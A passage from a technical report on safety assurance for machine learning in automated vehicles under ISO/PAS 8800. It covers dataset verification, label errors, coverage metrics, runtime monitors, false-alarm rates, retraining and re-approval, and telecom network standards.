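Hawkins calls these checks validation, but by ISO/PAS 8800's definitions they are mostly verification, because they compare the data with written requirements. Validation would mean checking whether data that meet all five requirements are good enough for a car on British roads.

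#### German roads and another camera

Removing German signs still leaves British signs missing from the dataset. For example, the British give-way sign has words on it, unlike the German one. DR2 does not rule out this gap, because a dataset containing only stop signs would satisfy it. DR4 should rule it out, since the British regulations define far more than 43 signs. The streets behind the signs are German too, and because traffic in Britain keeps to the left, many signs there appear on the other side of the picture. Mirroring the photographs would move the signs across but also reverse the lettering.

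Identical resolution is weak evidence that two cameras produce similar images. If the vehicle's lens has twice the field of view, a sign at 80 metres spans about half as many pixels. Hawkins notes that DR1 also covers the camera's mounting position, but it does not appear in the reported check. A verification set photographed in Britain with the vehicle's own camera would resolve most of these doubts.

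#### Balance by merging

DR4 requires equal numbers of images for each sign. Merging the rare signs changes this to equal numbers for each class, so the data still don't meet DR4. Suppose the merged wildlife class has 1,200 images, 1,150 of the deer sign and 50 of the wild horse sign. The class is as large as the others, but a model that misses every horse sign can still classify 96% of the class's images correctly.

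Merging can be reasonable if the car should react to all wildlife warnings in the same way. The team should then rewrite DR4 to require balance between groups of signs that need the same reaction, and still test each sign separately. Discarding speed limit signs is also risky, because the discarded images may include some of the few taken in heavy rain.

### What label errors do to the results

DR3 requires the whole sign to be inside the box, but it does not require the box to fit tightly. It also does not cover signs without a box. An inspector who samples finished boxes will miss these signs, so somebody has to search complete images.

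Missing bounding boxes are the main labelling error in several widely used datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four of these datasets, including the street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every possible object in three rounds, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people classified each object. Experts then counted the visible objects that still had no label.

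| Dataset | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that the original labels marked as "don't care", so not every object it counts is a labeling mistake. Most of the missing objects were small. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that the annotators were confident about, the missing boxes equaled only 2.4% of the original number of labels. But a distant stop sign may fill just 15 pixels, which puts it among the small objects whose labels are most often missing.

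Penquitt and colleagues found that detection scores depend heavily on label quality, while the ranking of models stays largely the same. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models but not for showing that either meets a safety limit.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 visible objects, of which 889 have labels, about the same share as in Cityscapes. A model finds 870 of the labeled objects, so its measured recall is 98%. If it finds only 40 of the 111 unlabeled objects, its true recall is 91%, so it would pass a 95% requirement that it doesn't actually meet. The test would also count those 40 correct detections as false alarms.

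Position labels can also be wrong. A rotating lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to complete one scan, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, with the largest errors for fast-moving objects. These errors changed test scores by more than a new leading method typically improves on the previous one. They matter more for detecting other vehicles than for detecting stop signs, which don't move.

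### Counting the combinations

DR5 demands the most data. The six features in the robustness requirement have three or four levels each, and Hawkins defines completeness as covering their combinations for all 43 classes:

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728, \qquad 1{,}728 \times 43 = 74{,}304$$

With about 52,000 images, at least 30% of these cells must be empty, even if no two images fall into the same one. After the team sets aside a fifth of the images for internal tests, at least 44% of the cells have no training image. (Removing and merging classes reduces the number of cells, but removing signs also reduces the number of images.)

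Real photographs also cluster in the common cells. Suppose heavy rain, heavy fog and severe damage each occur independently in one image in a hundred. All three then occur together in one image in a million, and a collection of 52,000 will probably contain none.

Filling every cell once still wouldn't be enough, because a model can't be expected to learn a difficult condition from one picture. Testing takes even more data. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is below 5% in every cell would take about 4.5 million signs without a miss.

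#### Leaving out impossible combinations

DR5 requires only "viable" combinations, so the team can leave out those that cannot occur, though Hawkins does not list them. For example, a team might exclude glare in the dark because the sun cannot cause it. That would remove 432 of the 1,728 combinations and leave 55,728 cells across the 43 classes, still more than the number of images. Excluding these combinations might also be a mistake, because an oncoming car's headlights can dazzle a camera at night.

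Aviation researchers have a stricter way of excluding combinations. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) studied a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. They removed a combination only if they could prove it was impossible or not safety-critical. For instance, two aircraft at very different altitudes cannot collide within the next few seconds. These exclusions reduced the number of combinations by roughly 60%. A similar cut for the traffic signs would leave about 30,000 cells, with fewer than two images per cell on average. But the aircraft exclusions follow from the physics of flight, and a team that excludes combinations of weather and sign damage has to rely more on judgement.

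The number of cells also depends on where the team draws the lines between levels. If "high" rain includes everything from a steady shower to a cloudburst, a dataset can fill the cell without including any cloudbursts. Narrower levels would reveal this gap but create many more cells.

#### Covering pairs

Pairwise coverage requires every pair of values from different features to appear together in at least one image. The six features have 183 such pairs, or 1,086 if the sign class counts as a seventh feature. Each image then covers 21 pairs, so a small number of images is enough. At least 172 are needed, because each of the 43 classes has to appear at four levels of rain. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* gives a simpler example with ten on-off settings, where six tests cover every pair of values, while covering every combination would take 1,024.

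*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) turns this into a score. For groups of $t$ values, the coverage of a dataset $D$ is

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $D^t$ is the set of groups that appear in the data and $U^t$ the set of all valid groups. If all 1,086 pairs are valid and 900 of them appear, the coverage is 0.83. A related score gives the share of groups in the test data that are missing from the training data.

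Counting pairs of features reveals gaps that counting single features does not show. *Dataset Insufficiencies in ADAS*, a blog post by the vendor Visage Technologies, points out that the driving dataset BDD100K has plenty of night images, but most of them show clear weather. A team that counted night images and rain images separately could miss the lack of rainy night images.

A data set can cover every pair of conditions and still lack some combinations of three. One image can show a half-hidden sign in daytime fog, another a half-hidden sign on a clear night, and a third a fully visible sign in fog at night. Together they cover every pair of these conditions, but none shows a half-hidden sign in fog at night. Hawkins gives a similar combination as an example of an especially hard one. A set that covers only pairs therefore does not meet DR5.

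The evidence that coverage improves a model is mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that the usefulness of coverage measures depends heavily on the dataset.

#### Making the missing images

The team in the BSI example found too few images with heavy rain, so it made more. It used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and inspected random samples of the AI's output.

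Synthetic images can fill any number of cells, but they do not show that the model will work in real weather. An inspector can reject an image that looks wrong, but may not notice subtler differences from real photographs, such as in how drops on a lens distort the edge of a sign. Ten versions of one photograph also show only one sign on one street.

The problem is worse if the test images come from the same generator. The model may learn to ignore the generator's version of rain, pass the test and fail in a real storm. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest adding simulated scenes with hazardous shadows to the test data, and describe the result as objective evidence that the system is safe under extreme conditions. This evidence is convincing only if someone has compared the simulated shadows with real ones. A team can make this kind of comparison by reserving its few real images of a rare condition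 for verification. If the model misses 2% of signs in synthetic rain and 10% in real rain, the synthetic results cannot support the safety claim.

### Who decides how much data is enough?

The Qualcomm framework turns general properties into numerical requirements. One example requires at least 2,200 frames of real test data. Another requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated. A dataset of 9,000 images fails, and so does one of 11,000 if only 9,500 are annotated. These rules are easy to check automatically, and checking the second would show that 1,500 images in the larger dataset had not gone through labelling.

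Abbaspour and colleagues say that reviewers should make sure 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain (ODD), but they give no calculation for that number or for the 2,200 frames. By the rule of three, if the model made no mistakes on 2,200 independent frames, we could claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.14% per frame. Consecutive frames from a few drives are not independent, so they would support only a much weaker claim.

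A third example is a precise requirement that can be met without serving its purpose. The dataset must include pedestrians who are no more than 70% occluded (hidden from view). A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass. To prepare the model for partly hidden pedestrians, the team would need to require a minimum number of examples at each level of occlusion.

A team can test whether more training data would help by training one model on half the images and another on all of them, then comparing their miss rates in each condition. If the miss rate in heavy rain drops from 12% with half the images to 8% with all of them, more rain images would probably help. If it stays the same, the team may need different images or another sensor.

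#### Nine properties and what the datasets document

The framework uses nine properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence, which has no direct counterpart among Hawkins's four criteria, means that no information leaks between the training data and the test data. A camera takes many nearly identical pictures of each sign, so if the team picks its internal test images at random, it will test the model on pictures almost the same as those the model learned from. The team can prevent this by keeping all the pictures of each sign in the same set. In the BSI example, other people create the verification data, which protects the final test but not the internal one.

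The Qualcomm team also looked for evidence of the nine properties in the published descriptions of well-known datasets. The descriptions of KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all contained explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. Those of nuScenes and Waymo contained no evidence of independence. Such a review is a useful first step for a company that wants to reuse public data, but it covers only the documents, not the images. A reader could not tell from KITTI's "partial" rating for accuracy that experts would find two in five visible objects unlabeled.

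#### What ISO/IEC 5259 adds

ISO/IEC 5259 is a general series on data quality for analytics and ML. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites its parts on terminology (Part 1), quality measures (Part 2), management requirements and guidelines (Part 3), a process framework (Part 4), governance (Part 5) and visualisation (Part 6).

A carmaker and its data supplier can use the series to agree on what a quality measure means and who is responsible for it. But the series covers analytics and ML in general, so the number of rainy images needed for a stop-sign detector still has to come from the car's safety requirements.

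### Measuring variety

Training data is complete if it includes every condition it should, and representative if those conditions appear as often as they should. European aviation guidance calls for evidence of both but sets no numerical thresholds for representativeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) therefore propose some in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*.

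Their method starts from a target distribution $P$, for example the share of driving time at each level of rain. Developers take it from real-world data if they can, and otherwise from simulations, statistical assumptions or experts. They then compare it with the distribution $Q$ in the dataset, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

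The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Stefani and colleagues call a value below 0.05 excellent, one from 0.05 to 0.15 good, and one of 0.5 or more a failure.

A dataset can score well even if it has too few examples of a dangerous condition. Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of driving but only 0.1% of the images. The divergence is about 0.01, which counts as excellent even though the dataset has a tenth of the heavy rain it should. If the dataset has no heavy rain, the method assigns that level a tiny probability to avoid dividing by zero. The divergence is then about 0.08, which still counts as good. Rare conditions have little weight in the sum, as they do in a model's average error. After this step, Stefani and colleagues check separately for completeness, which would show that heavy rain is missing, but not necessarily that there is too little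 of it.

The team also has to measure the variety of the training and verification data against different targets, because a single measure will give a misleading result for one of them. Training data with equal numbers of each sign will not match how often the signs appear on the road, and this mismatch is deliberate under DR4. Hawkins says that verification data should not be balanced this way.

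The word "coverage" can also cause confusion. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by De Gelder and colleagues: the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and the share of the driving data that fits the team's catalogue of scenarios. If the ODD includes snow but the team never drove in it and has no scenario for it, the catalogue can cover all the data even though the data misses part of the ODD.

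### Starting from somebody else's model

The team in the BSI example started with a network from the perception system of an autonomous truck and trained it further on the sign images, a technique called transfer learning. Hawkins argues that the two vehicles encounter scenes similar enough that starting from the truck's weights makes training faster without compromising the safety requirements.

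The truck's training images also shaped those weights, but the example does not describe those images or check them against the five data requirements. If the truck's developers had left faded signs unlabeled, their network would have learned to treat such signs as background. Further training on a dataset with few faded signs might not correct this.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open how far the team must investigate. The lifecycle must cover the datasets "used in the development of the AI system". A strict assessor could include the truck's data and ask for a safety analysis of it, while a more lenient one could treat the truck network as a starting point and rely on tests of the finished model. The August 2024 draft places transfer learning in an informative annex, which cannot add requirements.

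The stricter reading is hard to satisfy when a supplier keeps its data secret, as one engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues complained. The team then cannot trace an error to the original images or tell whether the test images were used to train the model. It can avoid the second problem by taking new verification photographs after the supplier delivers the model.

Pretrained models also help label data. Abbaspour and colleagues report that tools such as SAM 2, which outlines objects in images, reduce manual annotation work by up to 36% with nearly the same accuracy. However, a labelling model and a detector may overlook the same faded sign. The sign then has no label, so the test does not count the detector's miss as an error. People should therefore search the verification images for signs themselves before seeing the model's suggestions.

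## Monitoring a vehicle model on the road and replacing it with a retrained one

However carefully people search the verification images, a car will eventually pass a sign unlike any in the data. A runtime monitor can catch some of the resulting errors while the car is driving. Engineers find others only by comparing records from many cars. They then usually retrain the model and show that the new version is safe too. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both tasks. One requirement that Hawkins lists is that the team identify safety requirements to support the measures for keeping the AI system safe in operation.

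### What a monitor's specification contains

The specification must state what the monitor observes, at what threshold it raises an alarm, how quickly the car must react and what the safe reaction is. Engineers can find things to observe in the assurance argument. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robotic and autonomous systems, advises them to identify the assumptions that safety depends on and that may stop being true on the road, such as a minimum light level for a camera. In the BSI example, the evidence for the stop-sign detector covers haze only up to a level of 0.5, so the car needs to detect thicker haze.

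| What the monitor observes | Possible example | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | It rejects images that are too dark or too noisy | Mistakes on clear images |
| Inner activations, the values inside the network | It looks for patterns that accompanied earlier misses | New kinds of mistake |
| Outputs | It rejects a stop sign that appears for a single frame | Signs the model never reports |
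| Agreement with other sensors | It compares the camera's detections with a map or radar | Errors that the sources share |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the problem they look for. Some check whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain (ODD), some look for inputs that differ from the training data, and some look for signs that the particular model in use is about to fail. An unfamiliar input is only a rough warning of an error, because a model may classify a sign correctly on a kind of street missing from its training data and misclassify another on a familiar kind.

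*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, from Qualcomm, includes an example of a complete requirement, every part of which an assessor can test. It concerns a function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel only on certain roads. At least five times a second, the car must calculate a confidence score for whether it is on such a road. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin a controlled deceleration within 100 milliseconds.

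The time limit doesn't include the wait for the next score, which can last 200 milliseconds. With both delays, a car moving at 30 metres per second could travel nine metres before it reacts. The example also requires at least 99% of classifications to be correct and allows no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, ten hours contain 180,000, so the 99% requirement alone would allow 1,800 false ones. The ten-hour limit is 1,800 times stricter, so the 99% requirement has no practical effect.

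### Why a confidence score needs calibration

A model's own confidence score can be an unreliable monitor, because ordinary training does not guarantee that the score is calibrated. A calibrated score matches the real share of correct answers, so 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) warn in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence, for instance when conditions differ from those in the training data.

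To calibrate a model, the team runs it on labeled images that it did not learn from, groups the answers by score and counts the correct ones in each group. It can then correct the scores. A simple method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs $z_k$ by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two classes and raw outputs of 4 and 1, the winning class gets a score of 0.95 when $T$ is 1 and 0.82 when $T$ is 2. The team chooses the $T$ that brings the scores closest to the measured results. After calibration, the team knows what a threshold of 0.8 means. But with two classes, the answers keep their order from most to least confident, so the score is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

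A confidence score can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in an important condition. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 95% of the time in dry weather and 60% of the time in heavy rain. If one in seven of these answers comes from heavy rain, the average is exactly 90% and the score looks calibrated. A monitor that relies on it will accept far too many errors in the rain, so the team has to check calibration separately for each important condition.

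Calibration cannot help when a detector misses an object completely, because there is no detection to score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether a lidar detector's highest confidence score in each frame could help, treating a low value as a warning that the detector had missed something. The AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen frame with an error has a lower top score than one without, was only 0.436, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. This is probably because detectors miss more objects in crowded scenes, where they also find at least one object with high confidence.

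### How many alarms are false

The threshold determines how many errors the monitor catches and how many good frames it rejects. Suppose a model processes a million frames and gets 1% of them wrong, and its monitor catches 80% of the errors and rejects 2% of the good frames.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Model right | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
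| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

In a million frames, the monitor misses 2,000 errors, and 71% of its alarms are false because good frames outnumber bad ones 99 to 1. At ten frames a second, a million frames take about 28 hours, so the car gets a false alarm every five seconds on average. If the car braked at every alarm, the monitor would cause more danger than it prevented.

With the same monitor, a more accurate model produces a larger share of false alarms. If the model were wrong on only 0.1% of the frames, the monitor would raise 800 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, so 96% of all alarms would be false.

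The team can set the car to react only after alarms in three consecutive frames. If alarms in different frames were independent, the car would react to only 8 in a million sequences of three error-free frames, but it would also react to only 51% of errors lasting three frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their alarms are not independent, and the team has to measure the real rates on complete recordings.

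Another option is to use milder reactions for weaker evidence, such as lowering the top speed before asking the driver to take over. The Qualcomm example does this by reducing the top speed when confidence stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds. However, the car already alerts the driver and slows down at 0.80, so if both rules use the same score, the stronger reaction always comes first.

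### Dividing the safety requirements between model and monitor

One architecture assigns all the safety requirements to a conventionally programmed monitor. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines this design for a model that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The monitor measures voltage and temperature and can block the estimate when they indicate danger.

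This architecture suits retraining because the safety argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. But it works only if the monitor can intervene whenever the model fails dangerously. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes its monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and calls the approach a clear path to certification for the most safety-critical uses. That claim is too strong for any model with a dangerous failure that the monitor cannot detect.

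In the other architecture, the model and the monitor share the safety requirements. The battery monitor covers only some failures, so the model still has safety requirements to meet and the team has to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to it. For instance, a monitor that checks only for overheating would not detect an estimate stuck at a plausible value while the battery drains, and the car could lose power on a motorway.

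When the requirements are shared, the probability of an undetected error is

$$p_{\text{undetected}} = p_{\text{model}} \times (1 - c)$$

where $c$ is the share of the model's errors that the monitor catches. If the vehicle can tolerate one undetected error in 10,000 cases and the monitor catches 80%, the model may make one error in 2,000. The team has to measure $c$ on the errors of the model in use. A retrained model may make fewer errors but different ones, and the monitor may catch a smaller share of them.

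#### Freedom from interference

Both architectures need freedom from interference between model and monitor. A model on the same processor could overwrite the monitor's memory, use so much processor time that the monitor finishes too late, or send the monitor corrupted data. Engineers can protect the memory, reserve processor time for the monitor and add checks to the messages. They can also put the monitor on a separate chip, as an interviewee in Heyn and colleagues' study suggested.

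None of these measures gives the monitor a different view of the road. If the model and the monitor use images from the same dirty camera, both can run without faults and still fail to detect the same pedestrian.

#### Computing power and time

A monitor is useless if its alarm comes too late. A monitor can estimate a network's uncertainty by running the network many times with random changes and comparing the answers. Mohseni and colleagues cite a version for a steering network that needs 128 runs. If each run took 5 milliseconds and the runs happened one after another, a single estimate would take 640 milliseconds, during which a camera recording ten frames a second would deliver six more images.

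Recent monitors need much less computation. The final step of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor takes about 0.16 milliseconds on a standard processor. This excludes the time spent reading the detector's activations and summarising them, so a carmaker would have to time the whole process on the car's own computer.

### Recent tests of monitors for driving

Yatbaz and colleagues designed their monitor to identify frames in which a lidar detector has missed a road user up to 50 metres ahead. It summarises the detector's activations in each frame with simple statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small network processes the summaries of four successive frames. They trained the monitor on 560 scenes from the nuScenes dataset and tested it on 150 others. The detector had missed at least one road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames.

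| Share of error frames the monitor catches | Share of good frames it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80% setting, the monitor catches about 730 error frames and raises about 2,560 false alarms, so 78% of its alarms are false. It rejects good frames 25 times as often as the monitor in the illustration, and its proportion of false alarms is similar only because errors are common in this test. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor can supplement other evidence but should not serve as a safety mechanism by itself.

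The test also shows why a single overall score is a poor basis for choosing a monitor. Using four frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the monitor caught only 66% of error frames, down from 74%, though it also raised fewer false alarms. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) reports a similar result for monitors of camera detectors. For one detector on the KITTI dataset, the paper's new method raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.91 but also raised the share of error frames missed from 6% to 21%. A buyer should therefore ask for results at the threshold the car will use.

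Label errors also distort these tests. Some of the false alarms that Keser and Knoll examined came from frames where the detector had correctly found a vehicle or bicycle that was missing from the KITTI labels.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) monitor the whole driving system instead of one detector, using the messages between perception, prediction, planning and control to predict collisions. They tested their monitor only in simulated traffic, with Baidu's Apollo driving software. With false alarms in 5% of safe frames, it recognised more of the frames before a collision than the best alternative, by 38 percentage points on the highway and 30 in the city. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before impact on the highway and 2.8 seconds in the city. A car braking hard from 50 km/h stops in about two seconds, so many of these warnings would come in time. But at ten frames a second,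 a 5% rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average.

The team also searches for simulated situations that the monitor judges wrongly and retrains the monitor on them. This worked better than choosing new situations at random or searching only for collisions. Like the driving model, the monitor needs to be tested again after each update.

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether the path matches the reasoning. On 9 unsafe and 91 safe paths, the versions without lane information flagged five or six of the unsafe ones and raised 28 to 44 false alarms. The versions with lane information did better, with 18 to 38 false alarms. Nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. Checking for a match also can't identify unsafe paths that are consistent with the model's reasoning,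 as some of these were.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines two monitors. One compares different perception models, and the other looks for unfamiliar scenes and records them for later training. Its first evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately, so it gives no error rates.

### From field data to a new model

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation in about ten pages. It begins with planning, regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and safety measures, which include user guidance as well as technical protection. It then describes the steps that can lead to a new model: collecting field data, evaluating the risk, choosing countermeasures, and retraining, followed by renewed validation, approval and deployment. ISO 21448 also requires a field monitoring process. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation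 of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

#### Collecting the data

Cars record far more than they can send to the manufacturer, so the team has to decide what to keep. A car with a stop-sign detector could save a recording when the monitor raises an alarm, when the driver brakes and the system does not, or when the map shows a stop sign that the camera has not detected.

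Recording only when the monitor raises an alarm gives a biased sample. If the monitor catches 80% of the model's errors, the engineers never see the other 20%, and retraining on these recordings could leave those errors uncorrected. The team therefore also needs randomly chosen recordings, which people label without seeing the model's outputs.

The data can also reveal drift, a change over time in the model's operating conditions that can make it perform worse than in testing. Abbaspour and colleagues describe signs of drift that a team can track without labels, such as a growing difference between the model's activations in the field and in testing, or a change in its average confidence. Labels, which arrive later, show whether accuracy has fallen. Drift can also come from the car itself. A battery behaves differently as it ages, so Skoglund and colleagues want continuous checks that the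 assumptions behind the charge estimator's training data still hold.

#### Evaluating the risk and responding

Suppose that, under the assurance argument, cars may miss at most one stop sign per 1,000 miles. In their first million miles, they miss 400, well below the limit of 1,000. But 300 of these misses happen during the 50,000 miles driven in heavy rain, a rate of six per 1,000 miles. This serious problem isn't visible in the overall average, which is why Abbaspour and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately for different kinds of scenario.

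The team should act before a new model is ready. While it investigates the cause of the problem, it can restrict the ODD so that the function switches off in heavy rain, or have the car approach mapped junctions more slowly. If the recordings show water on the lens, a better wiper may help more than retraining.

If retraining is the right remedy, people label the recordings and add them to the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues use the term "data flywheel" for this loop of finding errors, relabeling, retraining and redeploying. They report that Waymo uses a separate model to find poor driving in records of more than 100 million autonomous miles.

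#### Approving the new version

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* says that ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation. This re-approval is separate from any legal approval of the software update.

Much of the test evidence for the old model does not apply to the retrained one. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of driving without a failure, and a company that repeated this test for each monthly update would have to keep 42 cars driving day and night. Most teams will therefore need to argue that some of the earlier results still hold, and the next example shows how such an argument can go wrong.

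### When a better model gets worse

Suppose the team retrains the stop-sign detector with thousands of rainy images, then tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 approaches to stop signs. The figures are again invented.

| Condition | Approaches | Missed by the old model | Missed by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 20 | 8 |
| Night | 1,500 | 10 | 6 |
| Heavy rain | 400 | 19 | 4 |
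| Sign partly hidden by branches | 100 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 25 |

The new model misses half as many signs overall, and the problem with rain is largely gone. An engineer who looked only at the total would release it, but its miss rate for partly hidden signs has risen from 1% to 7%. Training changes weights that the model uses in all conditions. If nearly all the signs in the new images are fully visible, the model may come to rely more on the complete outline.

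The increase is unlikely to be chance. If the new model also misses the one hidden sign that the old model missed, the two differ on six approaches, and the new model does worse on all six. If the models were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of this result.

The team can guard against this by setting a limit for every safety-relevant condition and rejecting any version that exceeds even one, whatever its average. The number of test cases determines how strict such a limit can be. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 100 hidden signs would show only that the miss rate is below about 3%.

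If the team also chooses each new version by its results on the same test images, those images gradually become part of development, and the scores overstate the model's performance. The team can keep the old set to check for regressions, but it needs some new verification images for every release.

Retraining can also invalidate the monitor. A monitor that reads activations is fitted to the old network's patterns, which may mean something else in the new one. Confidence scores may need to be recalibrated, and the same threshold may produce a different number of false alarms. The team therefore has to test the new model and its monitor together.

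Before the new version takes control, the team can run it silently in customers' cars alongside the old one. People then need to label only the cases where the two disagree, though this misses errors that both versions make. Some cars may lack the computing power to run two models.

### What the developer has to decide

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves detailed requirements open, so developers have to set the numbers for their own systems. ISO's August 2024 draft includes advice on distributional shift, monitoring the environment and modifying a model, but only in an informative annex.

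One decision is how many errors should trigger an investigation. Suppose the argument allows one missed sign per 1,000 miles and the fleet drives 100,000 miles a week. At that rate the cars would miss 100 signs in an average week, and chance alone would produce 130 or more in only about two weeks in a thousand. A trigger of 130 would therefore reveal a 30% increase with very few false alarms. A small test fleet that drives 1,000 miles a week would miss one sign on average, and chance alone would produce three or more in about four weeks a year. It would need to collect data for longer before a trigger meant much. (Both calculations assume independent misses. If a hundred cars miss the same faded sign, the team should count one problem at one place.)

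The team also has to decide how many tests to repeat after each kind of change, even if every modified system needs re-approval. The number of changed weights is a poor guide because a small change can affect many answers. Raising a monitor's threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 changes no weights but may greatly increase the number of alarms. A more useful measure is how many answers change on a fixed set of safety-relevant cases. The team can write down in advance which changes require the full set of tests, so that an assessor can judge those rules before there is pressure to meet a release date.

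Models from suppliers are harder to manage because the carmaker has the field recordings, while the supplier has the training data and the network. If the supplier treats the network as a trade secret, the carmaker cannot build a monitor that reads the network's activations. It also cannot tell whether an update corrected the cause of an error or only the examples the carmaker reported. It can still monitor the inputs and outputs and compare old and new versions on its own test cases.

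A contract can fill some of the gap. It could require the supplier to announce every change to the model, provide results for each safety-relevant condition, and let an independent assessor inspect the training data in confidence. The carmaker should also keep the right to return to the previous version, because it may discover a regression only after the update has reached its customers.

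## Deciding when machine learning in a telecommunication network is a safety matter

A car that communicates over a mobile network also depends on models that neither the carmaker nor its suppliers control, such as those the network operator uses for load balancing and energy saving. How such a model's mistakes affect people determines whether it needs the same kind of evidence as a stop-sign detector.

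### Why network standards describe availability instead of hazards

Vehicle engineers can rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability because they know the situations in which it occurs. A telecommunication operator carries films, payments and commands for machines over the same radio link and often cannot tell them apart, so it has no basis for these ratings.

Network specifications therefore describe the quality of the service. For controlling machines, for example, 3GPP asks for reliable communication with high availability and, in some cases, very short delays, according to *Cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains*, iTecSpec's copy of a 3GPP specification clause.

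An availability figure does not show how much danger an outage causes. A service that works 99.999% of the time is down for about five minutes a year. Those minutes could be one outage or 3,000 gaps of a tenth of a second. Most phone calls would continue through the gaps but not through the five-minute outage. A remotely controlled car moving at 50 km/h would travel 1.4 metres without commands during each gap.

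The division of responsibility is another reason network standards leave out hazards. *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021), by 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunication companies, explains that ISO 26262 assumes one manufacturer is responsible for the safety of one vehicle. V2X stands for "vehicle-to-everything" communication. In 2021 there was no agreed and certified method for evaluating the safety of a mobile connection end to end. 5GAA named railway radio and public safety networks as niche examples of mobile technology in safety-related or highly available systems.

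Six web searches found no functional safety standard from a telecommunication body for ML in public networks. The searches covered functional safety in connection with 5G, 3GPP's TS 22.104, the industrial group 5G-ACIA, V2X, and the transport standards of ETSI, the European telecommunication standards body. None of the queries mentioned ML, and none named ITU-T, the GSMA, the O-RAN Alliance or ATIS, so such a standard may still exist. The closest results were:

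- IEC's *Industrial networks* (2025), which has two short clauses on functional safety with 5G. It covers industrial automation, and the IEC is not a telecommunication body.
- ETSI's *Automated Vehicle Marshalling (AVM)* (2024) and SAE International's *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System* (2026), which deal with guiding empty cars at low speed. SAE is an automotive body.
- A report by an ITU (2022) focus group, which specifies the data needed to assess the safety of driving behaviour, not of a network.
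- A May 2026 report by ETSI on public mobile networks in road transport, which mentions "functional safety related standards" only in passing.

### The black channel

Engineers can send safety messages over a factory network by building the protection into the devices at each end and treating everything between them as a "black channel", whose inner workings they do not need to know. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2021) uses this principle. *Efficient integration of secure and safety critical industrial wireless sensor networks* points out that the channel itself is not covered by functional safety certification.

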